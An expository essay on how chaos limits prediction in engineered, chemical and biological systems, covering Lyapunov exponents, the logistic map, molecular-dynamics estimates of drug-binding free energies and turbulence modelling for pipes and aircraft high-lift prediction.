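# How common chaos is in the engineered, chemical and biological systems that plans depend on

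## What chaos is and how it limits a plan

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion of a deterministic system in which nearby starting states separate exponentially. A system is deterministic when its present state and its laws together determine everything it does later, so chaos involves no chance. Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the present state perfectly, and the small measurement error grows until the forecast is worthless. Mathematicians call this growth sensitive dependence.

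In an essay for The Latecomer, James Yorke traces the idea of chaos to James Clerk Maxwell's remarks on colliding gas molecules and Henri Poincaré's 1890 work on the orbits of three bodies. Edward Lorenz published a chaotic model in 1963, which prompted Yorke and his student T. Y. Li to write "Period Three Implies Chaos", the paper that gave the field its name. Soon afterwards, May (1976) pointed out in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* that very simple equations from biology and economics can produce fluctuations that look random.

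Anyone who plans to build an engine, make a drug or run a power grid has to predict what each step will do. How badly chaos obstructs the plan depends on where and how fast errors grow in these systems, and on which quantities the planner has to know.

### Error growth and the prediction horizon

Suppose that two copies of a chaotic system start a small distance d₀ apart. As long as the distance stays small, it grows on average as

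d(t) = d₀ exp(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate (if λ is positive) or converge (if it is negative). A system with many variables has as many exponents, but the largest soon dominates, because almost any error has some component in the fastest-growing direction. One divided by the largest positive exponent is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold. Exponential separation alone does not make chaos. Two bank accounts at the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but they grow without bound and anyone can forecast them.

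The prediction horizon T is the time after which the error in a forecast exceeds what the user can tolerate. Setting d(T) equal to the tolerance and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance/d₀)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a long review of the mathematics, stress that λ largely determines this time and that the starting error hardly matters. This is because the time depends on the starting error only through its logarithm. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times to the horizon, however accurate the measurement already was. Yorke writes in *The Latecomer* that twenty decimal places of accuracy instead of ten only double the length of an accurate forecast.

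Rounding errors in a computer behave the same way. In Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?*, Lorenz's three equations were solved in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and the computed trajectory (the exact sequence of states that one system passes through) stayed accurate until about time 35 in the model's units. Reaching time 60 required an accuracy of about 10⁻³² at every step, the limit of 128-bit arithmetic. That computation took 501 seconds, compared with 3 seconds at an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰.

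The simple formula assumes that errors of every size grow at one rate. Often they do not. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* gives each error size δ its own growth rate λ(δ) and adds up the time that an error spends at each size:

T = ∫ d(ln δ)/λ(δ), from the starting error to the tolerance

Large errors usually grow more slowly than tiny ones, so this horizon tends to be longer than the simple one, but better instruments can extend it by less. For fully developed turbulence, *Predictability in the large* reports a growth rate proportional to 1/δ², which simulations of simplified turbulence models support. With that rate in the integral, the horizon approaches a finite limit as the starting error goes to zero. The smallest errors grow so fast that removing them adds almost no time, so even the logarithmic gain disappears.

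### One rule, two kinds of behaviour

The logistic map shows all this in a single line. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, which might stand for the size of a population as a share of its maximum, and replaces it at each step:

x → r x(1 − x)

The constant r sets how strongly the population grows. At r = 4 the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.693, a textbook value that the teaching site Numeric Jungle (2026) reproduces numerically. Errors therefore double at each step on average. An error of one millionth reaches 0.1 in about 17 steps and an error of one billionth in about 27, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten steps.

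At r = 3.2 the same rule settles into a cycle that alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. Near the cycle, an error shrinks to about 16% of its size every two steps, so an error of 0.01 falls to about one ten-billionth after twenty steps. A forecaster who didn't know the starting value could still predict that x will be at one of these two values a thousand steps later, but not which one.

The logistic map is the most famous example of chaos, but it becomes chaotic only near r = 3.57, and some higher values still produce regular cycles, such as a three-step cycle at r = 3.83. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that someone who picks r at random between 0 and 4 will rarely find chaos. The chaotic values make up at most about 11% of that range.

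### What resembles chaos

Noise also makes the future uncertain, but it comes from outside the system, as random pushes that can't be predicted by measuring the present state. In practice noise and chaos are hard to tell apart, because noise can imitate sensitive dependence. Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2003) showed this in *Can noise induce chaos?*, using a model of a population that returns to one stable level from any starting size. Its Lyapunov exponent is −a, where a is the growth rate at low numbers. Random environmental variation of intensity σ² changes the average exponent to σ² − a. With a = 0.06 and σ² = 0.08, the exponent is +0.02, which is positive even though the underlying rule is not chaotic. This happens because the noise repeatedly pushes the population below half its stable level, where growth is nearly exponential and neighbouring trajectories separate for a while.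 Dennis and colleagues also found that the exponents with and without noise had opposite signs in a model fitted to laboratory flour beetles, and they advise against treating a positive exponent from a noisy system as a hallmark of chaos.

Threshold instability, in which a system changes to a different state once it passes some limit, need not involve chaos either. A marble on the ridge between two bowls may roll into either one, depending on a tiny difference in its position. Once it has rolled, it settles at the bottom and errors shrink. A planner can avoid this sensitivity by keeping away from the ridge, but a chaotic trajectory is sensitive to small differences all along its path.

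Errors about a fixed parameter are milder still in a system that is not chaotic. The logistic map rests at 0.5 when r = 2 and at about 0.524 when r = 2.1. Someone who has the wrong r makes the same mistake at every step, and one accurate calibration removes it permanently. In a chaotic system, an error in a parameter grows just as an error in the state does. In an example from Stochastic Lifestyle, changing one coefficient of Lorenz's equations from 10 to 10.000000000000001 made the two trajectories diverge at about time 45.

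### Large systems drawn at random

Unlike the logistic map, which has one variable, an aircraft or a cell has many. In *Chaos in high-dimensional dissipative dynamical systems*, Ispolatov, Madhok and colleagues (2015) studied how the chance of chaos changes with the number of variables, d. They wrote equations in which every variable affects every other through linear, quadratic and sometimes cubic terms, chose the coefficients at random, and added a term that keeps the motion bounded. They then ran the equations from random starting points and measured the largest Lyapunov exponent.

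Between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 trajectories were chaotic with three variables, rising to essentially all with about fifty. Regular cycles never made up more than 25% of trajectories and vanished as the number of variables grew. The result for many variables is more reliable than the result for few, because Ispolatov and colleagues describe 200 or fewer runs for each number of variables, too few on their own to measure a share as small as one in 10,000.

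Their explanation starts from the points at which a system could come to rest. Such a point can hold the system only if it is stable in all d directions. If each direction is stable with probability p, the chance that all of them are is p to the power d, which dwindles as d grows. For the quadratic equations p is about 0.85, and there are, on their count, 3d resting points. The chance that every one of these is unstable comes to

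(1 − pᵈ)³ᵈ

or about 0.0002 for three variables, one half for thirty and 0.96 for fifty. The curve fits the simulations reasonably well. As a derivation it is shakier: it treats the directions as independent, which Ispolatov and colleagues themselves call a strong approximation, and algebra permits as many as 3ᵈ resting points, far more than 3d.

Baron and Galla (2026), in *The disordered logistic map*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They linked thousands of logistic maps through random influences on one another. A single map settles to a constant value for r up to 3. In the limit of very many maps, even the weakest random coupling made the whole collection chaotic once r exceeded 2. A strong enough common influence, which affected all the maps alike, restored some of the regular cycles. Baron and Galla suggest that chaos may be more likely than regular motion in large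 systems with dissimilar parts.

Neither result gives the share of real systems that are chaotic, because engineers don't choose a machine's couplings at random and natural selection doesn't keep organisms at random. But if large generic systems tend to be chaotic, then engines and growing embryos are not steady by default, and we need to explain what makes them steady.

### Four ways to act in spite of sensitivity

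Averaging is the easiest option. At r = 4, no one can predict the logistic map's value fifty steps ahead from a start known to one part in a billion, but for almost every start its long-run mean is 0.5 and it spends about a fifth of its steps above 0.9. Chaos doesn't hinder a planner who needs only such a figure, or an ensemble average (the mean over many runs that start from slightly different states). Having more variables can even help. In *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems*, a 2014 preprint of the work on random equations, Ispolatov, Doebeli and colleagues report that above about 15 variables most chaotic trajectories wander through essentially all the space open to them, and that each variable, once rescaled, then approaches a single statistical distribution whatever the coefficients. Averaging doesn't help when a plan depends on one particular run.

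A stability margin is the distance kept between normal operation and the point where an instability begins. For example, an operator who could choose r for the logistic map might hold it at 2.8 because the resting state becomes unstable at 3. Keeping a margin requires knowing where the limit is, but almost nothing about the present state. It usually reduces performance somewhat.

Restoration is a system's built-in tendency to return to a standard value after a disturbance, so that errors shrink. A self-righting boat has it, and so does the logistic map at r = 3.2. It works on disturbances that no one has measured or foreseen, as long as they are not too large.

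Feedback correction means measuring a system as it runs and adjusting it before errors grow large. It replaces one long forecast with many short ones. At r = 4, if an observer measures x to within one millionth every ten steps, the error typically stays below about one thousandth, however long the run. A pinball player who cannot forecast the tenth bounce can still watch the ball and use the flippers. Feedback correction works when the planner can measure, decide and act within a few Lyapunov times and can push the system hard enough.

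### Steering a chaotic system with small pushes

Sensitivity also lets small changes steer a chaotic system. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) gives a method for doing this. Such a system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles within its range of motion. It passes close to each of them from time to time but never stays, because the slightest deviation grows. The method is to pick the cycle with the best performance and wait until the system comes near it. A small, calculated change in an adjustable parameter then puts the next state on a path back to the cycle. Another small change corrects the state whenever it begins to drift away.

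A simple version works on the logistic map at r = 3.9, where the map is chaotic. The map has an unstable resting value of about 0.7436, and a small error around that value nearly doubles and changes sign at each step. If x is 0.001 above the resting value, raising r by 0.01 for one step cancels the error almost exactly. If the operator can never change r by more than 0.01, the correction works only when x is within about 0.001 of the resting value, and x will typically wander for a few hundred steps before it gets that close.

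This wait is necessary because the pushes must be small. Ott and colleagues showed that its average length grows as the largest permitted push shrinks, following an inverse power law, and simulations of a two-variable map agreed. Noise occasionally knocks the system off the cycle, and it then wanders chaotically until it comes near again. By the end of 1990, experimenters had used the method to hold a physical system on one unstable cycle and then switch it to another.

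Ott and colleagues recommend building chaos into a device that has to serve several purposes, because small pushes can make a chaotic system follow any of many cycles, whereas they barely change a stable cycle. The method can only select cycles the system already has, and it does not extend how far ahead a chaotic system left to itself can be forecast.

### Looking for chaos in data

Analysts often have a record of a system's behavior but no equations for it. They must first reconstruct the system's state, usually from a single measured quantity z. A list of present and earlier values, z(t), z(t − T), z(t − 2T) and so on, can stand in for the unmeasured variables because those variables affect how z changes. Ott and colleagues say that a system of D dimensions typically needs 2D + 1 values. The analyst then finds moments when two such lists nearly match and estimates the Lyapunov exponent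 from how fast they diverge. Analysts also commonly fit a model to the record and average the rate at which small differences grow along one of the model's trajectories.

Either estimate can come out positive by accident, so a surrogate data test compares the record with randomised copies of itself. Typically the copies keep the strength of every frequency in the record but scramble the timing, which preserves ordinary correlations and removes any other structure. If the real record gives a value far outside the spread of the copies, simple linear noise is unlikely to have produced it. This doesn't establish chaos, because a regular cycle disturbed by noise or a record whose character changes halfway can give the same result.

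Chaos is hard to detect reliably in short, noisy records. In the logistic map at r = 4, with measurement errors of 0.01, two matching states are half the whole range apart after fewer than six doublings, so only five or six points can show exponential growth. Close matches are also rare in short records. Finding neighbours within a tenth of the range in three dimensions takes on the order of a thousand points, and a population record may have a few dozen. Simulations avoid these problems because they can be rerun, whereas field biologists cannot repeat a century of counts. *Modelling the mechanics of exploration in larval Drosophila* combined four separate measures of chaos in a model of a crawling fly larva and could estimate one of them over 1,000 trials.

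### What "pervasive" could mean

In The Latecomer, Yorke holds that most of the world we see is chaotic, but he also says with confidence that July in Texas will be hot. Both claims can be right, because "chaos is pervasive" has more than one meaning.

"How common chaos is" may mean the share of systems that are chaotic or the share of the quantities a planner needs that are unpredictable. The first share depends heavily on which systems are counted. It is small for logistic maps with r drawn at random and nearly total for random equations in fifty variables. The second depends on what the planner needs to know. A farmer choosing a crop for Texas needs to know the July climate but not the temperature on a given afternoon, so everything the farmer needs may be predictable even if the system is fully chaotic.

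Finally, it may refer to the share of routes to a goal that depend on unpredictable quantities. An expedition can't be planned if it must know three months ahead which day a storm will arrive, but it doesn't need the date if it packs for storms or travels by tunnel. This share is the hardest to estimate because nobody can list every route to a goal. A planner who needs only one workable route may succeed even when chaos rules out most of the others.

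## Simulated molecules, whose paths diverge while their averages repeat

Molecular dynamics simulates matter atom by atom. Chemists use it to estimate how tightly a proposed drug will bind to a protein, or how a new material will behave, before anyone makes the substance. Averaging works well here despite the chaos. The paths of the simulated atoms become unpredictable within picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but averages over many paths can agree closely when chemists repeat the calculation.

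### From forces to a trajectory

A simulation starts with a position and a velocity for every atom. It also needs a force field, which is a formula for the potential energy U of any arrangement of the atoms. The formula adds up many simple terms, as Patrone and Dienstfrey explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Molecular Dynamics* (2018). Bonds behave roughly like springs. Two charged atoms have an energy proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. A common term for the remaining forces between two atoms is

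U(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

where σ sets the size of the atoms and ε the strength of their attraction. Chemists choose these constants to match quantum-mechanical calculations and laboratory measurements.

The program then computes the force on each atom from the slope of U, divides by the atom's mass to get its acceleration (Newton's second law), moves all the atoms forward by a small time step and starts again. A step typically lasts 2 to 4 femtoseconds (thousandths of a picosecond), because longer steps would skip over the fastest vibrations. A nanosecond of motion takes 250,000 to 500,000 steps.

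In *Chaos in protein dynamics* (1997), Braxenthaler, Unger and colleagues measured how fast small errors grow in a simulation of a protein fragment in water. They ran the simulation, then repeated it with the atoms displaced by 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ ångström (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the size of an atom). Within 1 to 2 picoseconds the two runs differed by about 1 ångström, whether the fragment had started out folded, compact or extended. A marked change of shape in the original run did not appear in the second if the atoms had been displaced more than 1 to 2 picoseconds before it. They present evidence that the sensitivity comes from the physics of the protein and not from numerical instability in the calculation.

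Growth from 10⁻⁹ to 1 ångström is a factor of about e²¹. If the growth is exponential throughout, the Lyapunov time is about 0.1 picoseconds or less, and forecasting each further picosecond requires at least four more decimal places in the starting positions. Following one trajectory accurately for a nanosecond would require more than 4,000 decimal places, whereas ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16.

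### Why a wrong trajectory can give the right average

A chemist rarely needs to know where one atom will be. Density, pressure and binding strength are thermodynamic quantities, which belong to the whole distribution of states that the atoms can occupy. Many of them are averages of the form

⟨G⟩ = ∫ P(X) G(X) dX ≈ (1/M) Σ G(Xᵢ)

where X is a state (the positions and momenta of all the atoms), P(X) is its probability and G(X) is the value of the quantity in that state. At a fixed temperature, states of higher energy are exponentially less probable. Nobody can work out the integral directly for thousands of atoms, so the simulation supplies M sample states instead. Patrone and Dienstfrey describe molecular dynamics as a "deterministic random-number generator". Errors in the trajectory do no harm as long as it still visits the states in the right proportions.

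Averages can repeat while paths diverge if the system is mixing, meaning that any starting collection of states, however tightly bunched, eventually spreads into the same distribution. Wan, Sinclair and Coveney (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Classical Molecular Dynamics*, compare this to perfume that escapes from a bottle and fills a room evenly. Neighbouring trajectories have to separate for the states to spread, so the divergence that prevents forecasts of a single path also erases the influence of the starting point. Rounding errors push the computed run onto a different trajectory, but the new one samples the same distribution.

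For the averages to be reliable, the force field must give each state roughly the right energy, the finite time steps must not distort the distribution, and the runs must sample enough of it. The system must also be ergodic, which means that a long enough run visits states in proportion to their probabilities. Patrone and Dienstfrey assume ergodicity, as most researchers do, because it is hard to prove rigorously.

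A single run can give a usefully accurate average long before the molecules have passed through every arrangement. The density of a simulated box of water, for example, settles well before then. In practice, the time needed depends on the slowest change that affects the quantity being averaged. Wan and colleagues argue that the average over a single run equals the average over the distribution only after an astronomically long time, about as long as the system takes to return to its starting state. Exact equality may require that much time.

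### Drug binding

A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and chemists measure how tightly it attaches by the binding free energy ΔG, in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). It is related to the dissociation constant K, the concentration of free drug at which half the protein molecules have one attached, by

ΔG = RT ln K

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.593 kcal/mol. A tenfold change in binding strength therefore corresponds to 0.593 × ln 10, or about 1.4 kcal/mol. Simulators aim for an error of about 1 kcal/mol, which is a factor of about five.

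Wan and colleagues collected results from three methods of calculating ΔG. The quickest, MMPBSA, takes snapshots from a simulation of the drug on the protein, replaces the surrounding water with a uniform medium, and subtracts the energies of the separate molecules from the energy of the pair. Thermodynamic integration and FEP+, a commercial program from the company Schrödinger, are "alchemical" methods. They gradually turn one drug molecule into another through intermediates that could not physically exist, once on the protein and once in water. The difference between the energies of these two changes gives the difference between the drugs' binding energies. Alchemical methods can also make a single molecule vanish, which gives its absolute binding energy.

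| Method | Largest reported difference between runs (kcal/mol) | Equivalent factor in binding strength |
|---|---|---|
| MMPBSA, small molecules | more than 10 | more than 20 million |
| MMPBSA, large or flexible molecules | 43 | about 10³¹ |
| Thermodynamic integration, absolute, 5 runs | about 7 | about 100,000 |
| Thermodynamic integration, relative, 5 runs | 1.58 | about 14 |
| FEP+, relative, 30 runs | 3.9 | about 700 |

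Two MMPBSA runs on the same molecule can differ by more than 8.7 kcal/mol, the width of the range that contains the binding energies of most drug-like molecules of interest (−6.5 to −15.2 kcal/mol). The thermodynamic integration runs differed only in the atoms' random starting velocities. FEP+ estimates an error from each run, but the 30 runs differed by much more than those estimates, so someone with only one run would have had no warning of how much the results vary.

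Wan and colleagues' remedy is to make many short runs and average them. For MMPBSA with small molecules they typically use 25 runs, each with its own random starting velocities and 4 nanoseconds of recorded motion. If single runs scatter with standard deviation s, the error of the mean of N independent runs is

s/√N

so 25 runs reduce the error to a fifth of a single run's. With a scatter of 3 kcal/mol, for example, the mean would be uncertain by 0.6. Halving that again would take 100 runs. Because the runs are independent, a large computer can do them all at once, in the time that one would take.

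No theory gives the right number of runs in advance. Wan and colleagues suggest adding runs until one more makes no significant difference to the result, but this can mean stopping too early, because a 26th run typically moves the mean by only a fifth of the remaining error. Checking the error itself is safer. To estimate it, they draw 25 results at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, and take the mean. They do this more than 10,000 times and estimate the error from the spread of the means.

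### Where averaging fails

Rare transitions cause the most trouble for these averages. Suppose that a protein changes shape about once a microsecond. Twenty-five runs of 4 nanoseconds cover 100 nanoseconds, so the chance that any of them includes the change is only about one in ten. If none does, the average will describe only the starting shape, even if both shapes affect binding. The runs may even agree well because they all stayed in that shape, and Wan and colleagues warn that a small spread does not prove that the average has settled.

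In *Predictable Accuracy of Martini 3 Absolute Protein–Ligand Binding Free Energies*, Walter and Bereau (2026) describe a milder form of this problem. They calculated how strongly 172 molecules bind to 15 proteins using Martini, a force field that saves computing time by treating several atoms as one bead. They ran the protein part of each calculation three times, and the repeats occasionally settled on different binding positions. Several repeats captured this variation more efficiently than one longer run and gave a more reliable estimate of the error.

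Chemists have also tried to speed up the crossing between shapes, for instance by letting copies of the system at different effective temperatures swap states, but this doesn't always help. The version in FEP+ appears to underestimate differences in binding energy, and Wan and colleagues report that the error grows as the runs get longer. *Generative Nested Sampling of Atomistic Thermodynamic Landscapes* (Coretti, Unglert and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to propose whole new arrangements of particles instead of moving them step by step. In tests on two-dimensional disks, this method needed up to a hundred times fewer energy calculations and about 30% less computing time. The network was least efficient for dense, disordered arrangements, which suggests it may work less well for proteins in water.

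Averages also converge slowly when a few extreme values contribute much of the total. Wan and colleagues examined calculated binding energies for 250 drug-protein pairs, and most of the distributions had heavier tails than a normal curve, as distributions of turbulence measurements often do. The 1/√N rule still holds for independent runs if the variance is finite, but a small set of runs may miss the extremes and understate the error.

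One alchemical formula is especially vulnerable. It calculates a free energy from the work W done in many rapid switches between two molecules:

ΔG = −kT ln⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩

A switch that needs 5kT less work than the others, where k is Boltzmann's constant, counts about 150 times as much in the average, so a small sample that misses such switches usually gives too high an answer. In *Comparative Analysis of Relative Ligand Binding Free Energy Simulation Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 100 switches in each direction and combined the two sets with an estimator that depends less on these low-work switches.

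### Errors that more runs cannot cure

Walter and Bereau's repeated simulations agreed closely, with a median uncertainty of 0.23 kcal/mol, but the calculated binding was too weak for every protein, by 5.7 kcal/mol on average. This error came from the force field, so more runs would have reduced the uncertainty without correcting the error.

Calibration helped, as it does when a constant is wrong in a system that is not chaotic. The error grew with the number of charged amino acids around the binding site, and a linear correction for that number reduced the average error to 1.2 kcal/mol. That is only a modest improvement on guessing the average binding energy of the other proteins, which gives an error of 1.6 kcal/mol.

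Better force fields are the more general solution. Chemists have traditionally tuned them by hand, but Blanco-González, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch*, trained a neural network to set all the constants. The resulting force field predicted relative binding energies about as well as established ones.

Random error can look like systematic error when there are too few runs. One group reported that the calculated properties of haemoglobin changed steadily with the size of the box of water around it, and concluded that the box had to be 150 ångström wide. Wan and colleagues attribute the trend to a lack of repeated runs. They recommend controlling random error before looking for systematic error.

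Wan and colleagues also report that computer arithmetic biases the averages themselves in simple chaotic systems, and that higher precision does not remove the bias. It arises because floating-point numbers, the standard way of storing fractions, can take only finitely many values.

A rule even simpler than the logistic map shows how that can happen. It doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part and repeats. The rule is chaotic, and its long-run average is 0.5 from almost every starting number. But a computer stores the number in binary, where doubling shifts every digit one place to the left. A number with 53 binary digits after the point runs out of digits within 53 steps and then stays at exactly 0, so its long-run average is 0. With 113 digits, the same happens within 113 steps.

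Molecular simulations round at every step and don't match binary arithmetic so neatly. Wan and colleagues say only that molecular dynamics may have a bias of this kind. If it does, the resulting error in binding energies can be no larger than the current disagreement with experiment, unless another error cancels it.

### Current accuracy

In December 2025 OpenFE, an industry-funded consortium that writes free software for alchemical calculations, released an assessment covering more than 1,700 molecules, which has since appeared in a journal. OpenFE reported that the results were reproducible and that its software ranked molecules almost as well as the best commercial programs. According to OpenFE's *Open Free Energy Delivers Industry-Validated Accuracy Across 15 Pharmaceutical Companies* (2026), pharmaceutical companies also ran blind tests on molecules from their own unpublished projects.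 OpenFE was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't check the private data, but blind tests on new molecules are harder to pass than tests on published ones.

Lee and colleagues compared four alchemical methods on 80 changes of one molecule into another, across eight proteins, and averaged four independent runs of each. The typical (root-mean-square) error against experiment ranged from 1.24 to 1.44 kcal/mol, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. All four methods made their largest errors on the same two proteins. A shared fault in the force field could explain this, though Lee and colleagues attribute many of these errors to large structural differences between the two molecules, which also make sampling harder.

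Laboratory measurements vary too. Walter and Bereau cite a large comparison in which FEP+ had a typical error of 1.25 kcal/mol, while repeated experiments differed by 0.91 kcal/mol. They also report that an earlier set of OpenFE calculations took an average of about 29 hours per molecule on a graphics processor.

An error of 1.25 kcal/mol corresponds to about a factor of eight in binding strength. That is accurate enough to rule out the weakest candidates, but often not accurate enough to pick the best of several closely related molecules, so chemists still make the most promising ones and measure them.

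## Turbulent flow in pipes, aircraft and fusion plasmas

Turbulence is irregular, swirling motion in which eddies of many sizes form, stretch and break up into smaller ones. It appears when a fluid's momentum overwhelms its viscosity, or internal friction. The Reynolds number compares the two:

Re = UD/ν

where U is a typical speed, D a typical length (such as the diameter of a pipe or the front-to-back depth of a wing) and ν the kinematic viscosity. Flow in a pipe is usually smooth, or laminar, below about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000. For an airliner's wing at landing the number is in the tens of millions.

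Engineers, like the chemists who simulate molecules, mostly need averages. Simulating every eddy usually takes too much computation, so they rely on laws fitted to measurements and on approximate models of the eddies' average effects. Most of the errors in their predictions come from those models.

### How quickly the detail becomes unpredictable

Faisst and Eckhardt, in *Sensitive dependence on initial conditions in transition to turbulence in pipe flow*, simulated pipe flow at Reynolds numbers around 2,000, where turbulence barely survives. They tracked pairs of flows that began almost identical and found a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.065 per D/U, the time the fluid takes to travel one pipe diameter. An error therefore doubles in the time the fluid travels about ten diameters.

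Errors grow faster at higher Reynolds numbers (Re). Boffetta and Musacchio (2017), in *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence*, simulated turbulence in a box without walls at Reynolds numbers from 434 to 8,224. Over that range, the Lyapunov time fell from about a third to about a nineteenth of the characteristic time of the largest eddies. The Lyapunov exponent, multiplied by that characteristic time, grew as Re to the power 0.64. Theory predicts a power of 0.5 if the smallest eddies alone determine how fast errors grow.

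The large eddies stayed predictable for much longer. An error scrambled the smallest eddies first, then spread to wider and slower ones. The time it took to reach eddies of a given width was proportional to that width to the power 2/3, so eddies eight times as wide stayed predictable four times as long. Once the error was large, its growth rate no longer depended on the Reynolds number or the Lyapunov exponent. Boffetta and Musacchio give the weather as an everyday example, since forecasts work for days even though the fastest eddies near the ground change within a fraction of a second.

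### What engineers predict instead

The pressure that a pump must supply to push fluid through a pipe of length L is

Δp = f (L/D) ρU²/2

where ρ is the fluid's density and f the friction factor, a number that depends on the Reynolds number and the roughness of the wall.

For a smooth pipe, f follows from the way the mean velocity V rises with distance y from the wall. The friction τ on each unit of wall area sets a natural speed, u* = √(τ/ρ). Slightly further out, viscosity no longer matters directly and y is the only length left that can, so V must rise at a rate proportional to u*/y. Adding up this rise gives the logarithmic law

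V/u* = (1/κ) ln(y u*/ν) + B

Experiments put κ at about 0.4 and B at about 5. Averaging the law across the pipe, and adjusting the constants slightly to fit measurements, gives

1/√f = 2 log₁₀(Re √f) − 0.8

When water flows at 2 m/s through 100 m of smooth pipe 0.1 m wide, the Reynolds number is 200,000 and the friction factor f is about 0.016. The pressure drop is therefore 0.016 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 32,000 pascals, or about 0.3 bar. For clean, smooth pipes, the formula is typically accurate to within a few per cent.

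The flow in the same pipe is strongly chaotic. *Synchronization of Low Reynolds Number Plane Couette Turbulence* (2021) cites a Lyapunov exponent of 0.021 for turbulent channels and pipes, with time measured in units of ν/u*². In this pipe that unit is about an eighth of a millisecond, which makes the Lyapunov time about 6 milliseconds. The true value is probably shorter, because the cited simulations had lower Reynolds numbers than this pipe. The water takes 50 seconds to pass through, or more than 8,000 Lyapunov times, yet the engineer can still size the pump with a simple calculation.

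Engineers calculate lift and drag in a similar way, as ρU²/2 times the wing's area times a coefficient that they measure or compute for each shape. For heat transfer in a pipe a common formula is

Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^0.4

where Nu is the heat flow compared with conduction through still fluid, and Pr compares how fast momentum and heat spread (about 7 for water at room temperature). In the example it gives about 5,000 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between wall and water. Errors of up to 25% are common, so designers make heat exchangers somewhat larger than the formula requires.

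### Averaging the equations

An aircraft has no such simple formula, so engineers solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion on a computer. The method that takes the least computation is Reynolds averaging, which splits each velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, u = U + u′, and averages the equations. The fluctuations average to zero, but their products do not. If a velocity is 1 for half the time and 3 for the other half, its mean is 2, but the mean of its square is 5, not 4, because the squared fluctuations average 1.

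Since the equations multiply velocities together, averaging leaves unknown terms such as ⟨u′v′⟩, which represents the momentum that eddies carry across the flow. An exact equation for that term exists, but it contains products of three fluctuations, whose own equation contains products of four, and so on without end. A turbulence model cuts the chain short with an assumption. The usual one is that eddies mix momentum as extra viscosity would:

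−⟨u′v′⟩ = ν_t dU/dy

Modellers calculate the "eddy viscosity" ν_t from further equations whose constants they tuned to simple flows. Engineers call the whole method RANS, for Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes.

Direct numerical simulation resolves even the smallest eddies, so it needs no turbulence model. The computation required rises so steeply with the Reynolds number that no computer can simulate a whole airliner in flight this way. Boffetta and Musacchio needed 512 times as many grid points, over a billion instead of two million, to raise the Reynolds number 19-fold.

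Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large eddies and models the small ones. Near a wall even the important eddies are tiny, so aircraft engineers usually model the flow there with a formula such as the logarithmic law (wall-modelled LES) or with RANS (hybrid methods). Zauner, Sansica and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM*, report that a hybrid simulation of an airliner took ten times as much computing as a steady RANS calculation. NASA used Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, for a wall-modelled simulation at a Reynolds number of 30 million, according to Aerospace America.

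### Stall

A wing produces more lift as it tilts further into the wind, until the air stops following its upper surface. This is called separation, and the resulting loss of lift is called stall. The maximum lift coefficient determines how slowly an aircraft can land. If the coefficient is 5% lower than predicted, the stalling speed is about 2.5% higher.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) runs workshops in which many groups compute the lift of the same aircraft, with slats extended at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, and compare their results with wind-tunnel measurements. It held the fifth in August 2024, and by July 2025 AIAA had not set a date for a sixth. The AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 Overall Summary* (2024), a preliminary analysis, gives the scatter between groups' lift coefficients near maximum lift:

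| Wing and body with | RANS | Hybrid RANS/LES | Wall-modelled LES |
|---|---|---|---|
| slats | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| slats and flaps | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| slats, flaps and engine housing | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Scatter here means 2√3 times the standard deviation, which is the full width of an evenly spread set of results. The organisers would expect two wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01. The maximum is roughly 2.5 for an airliner of this kind, so the RANS results span about a fifth of that value or more.

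Every RANS calculation also showed false patches of separation behind the brackets that hold the slats. All the LES and hybrid simulations gave more realistic flow past stall, but their agreement does not show that they are correct. About half the groups using wall-modelled LES substantially overestimated how well the air followed the flaps. At a lower angle of attack, with all the parts attached, RANS results varied least, with a scatter of 0.10 compared with 0.17 for wall-modelled LES and 0.26 for the hybrids.

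Zauner and colleagues' hybrid simulations came within about 5% of the measured maximum lift. NASA's target for wall-modelled LES is also 5%. Coleman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications*, summarise a NASA meeting of May 2025. Participants agreed that there had been significant progress, but noted that nobody had yet predicted the maximum lift of a realistic aircraft shape that modellers had not already used to check their methods. Such a prediction would be a much stronger test, because modellers who know the measured lift can choose grids and settings that reproduce it.

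### Why chaos is not the main cause of the stall errors

A steady RANS calculation contains no chaotic eddies, because the equations are averaged before they are solved. Chaos in the computed flow therefore cannot explain RANS's errors, which are largest near stall. The workshop's simplest test, a wing and body without slats or flaps, also suggests a cause other than chaos. Carefully converged RANS calculations with one turbulence model agreed on the lift coefficient to within 0.004. The range widened to 0.02 when the organisers included other models and less careful calculations.

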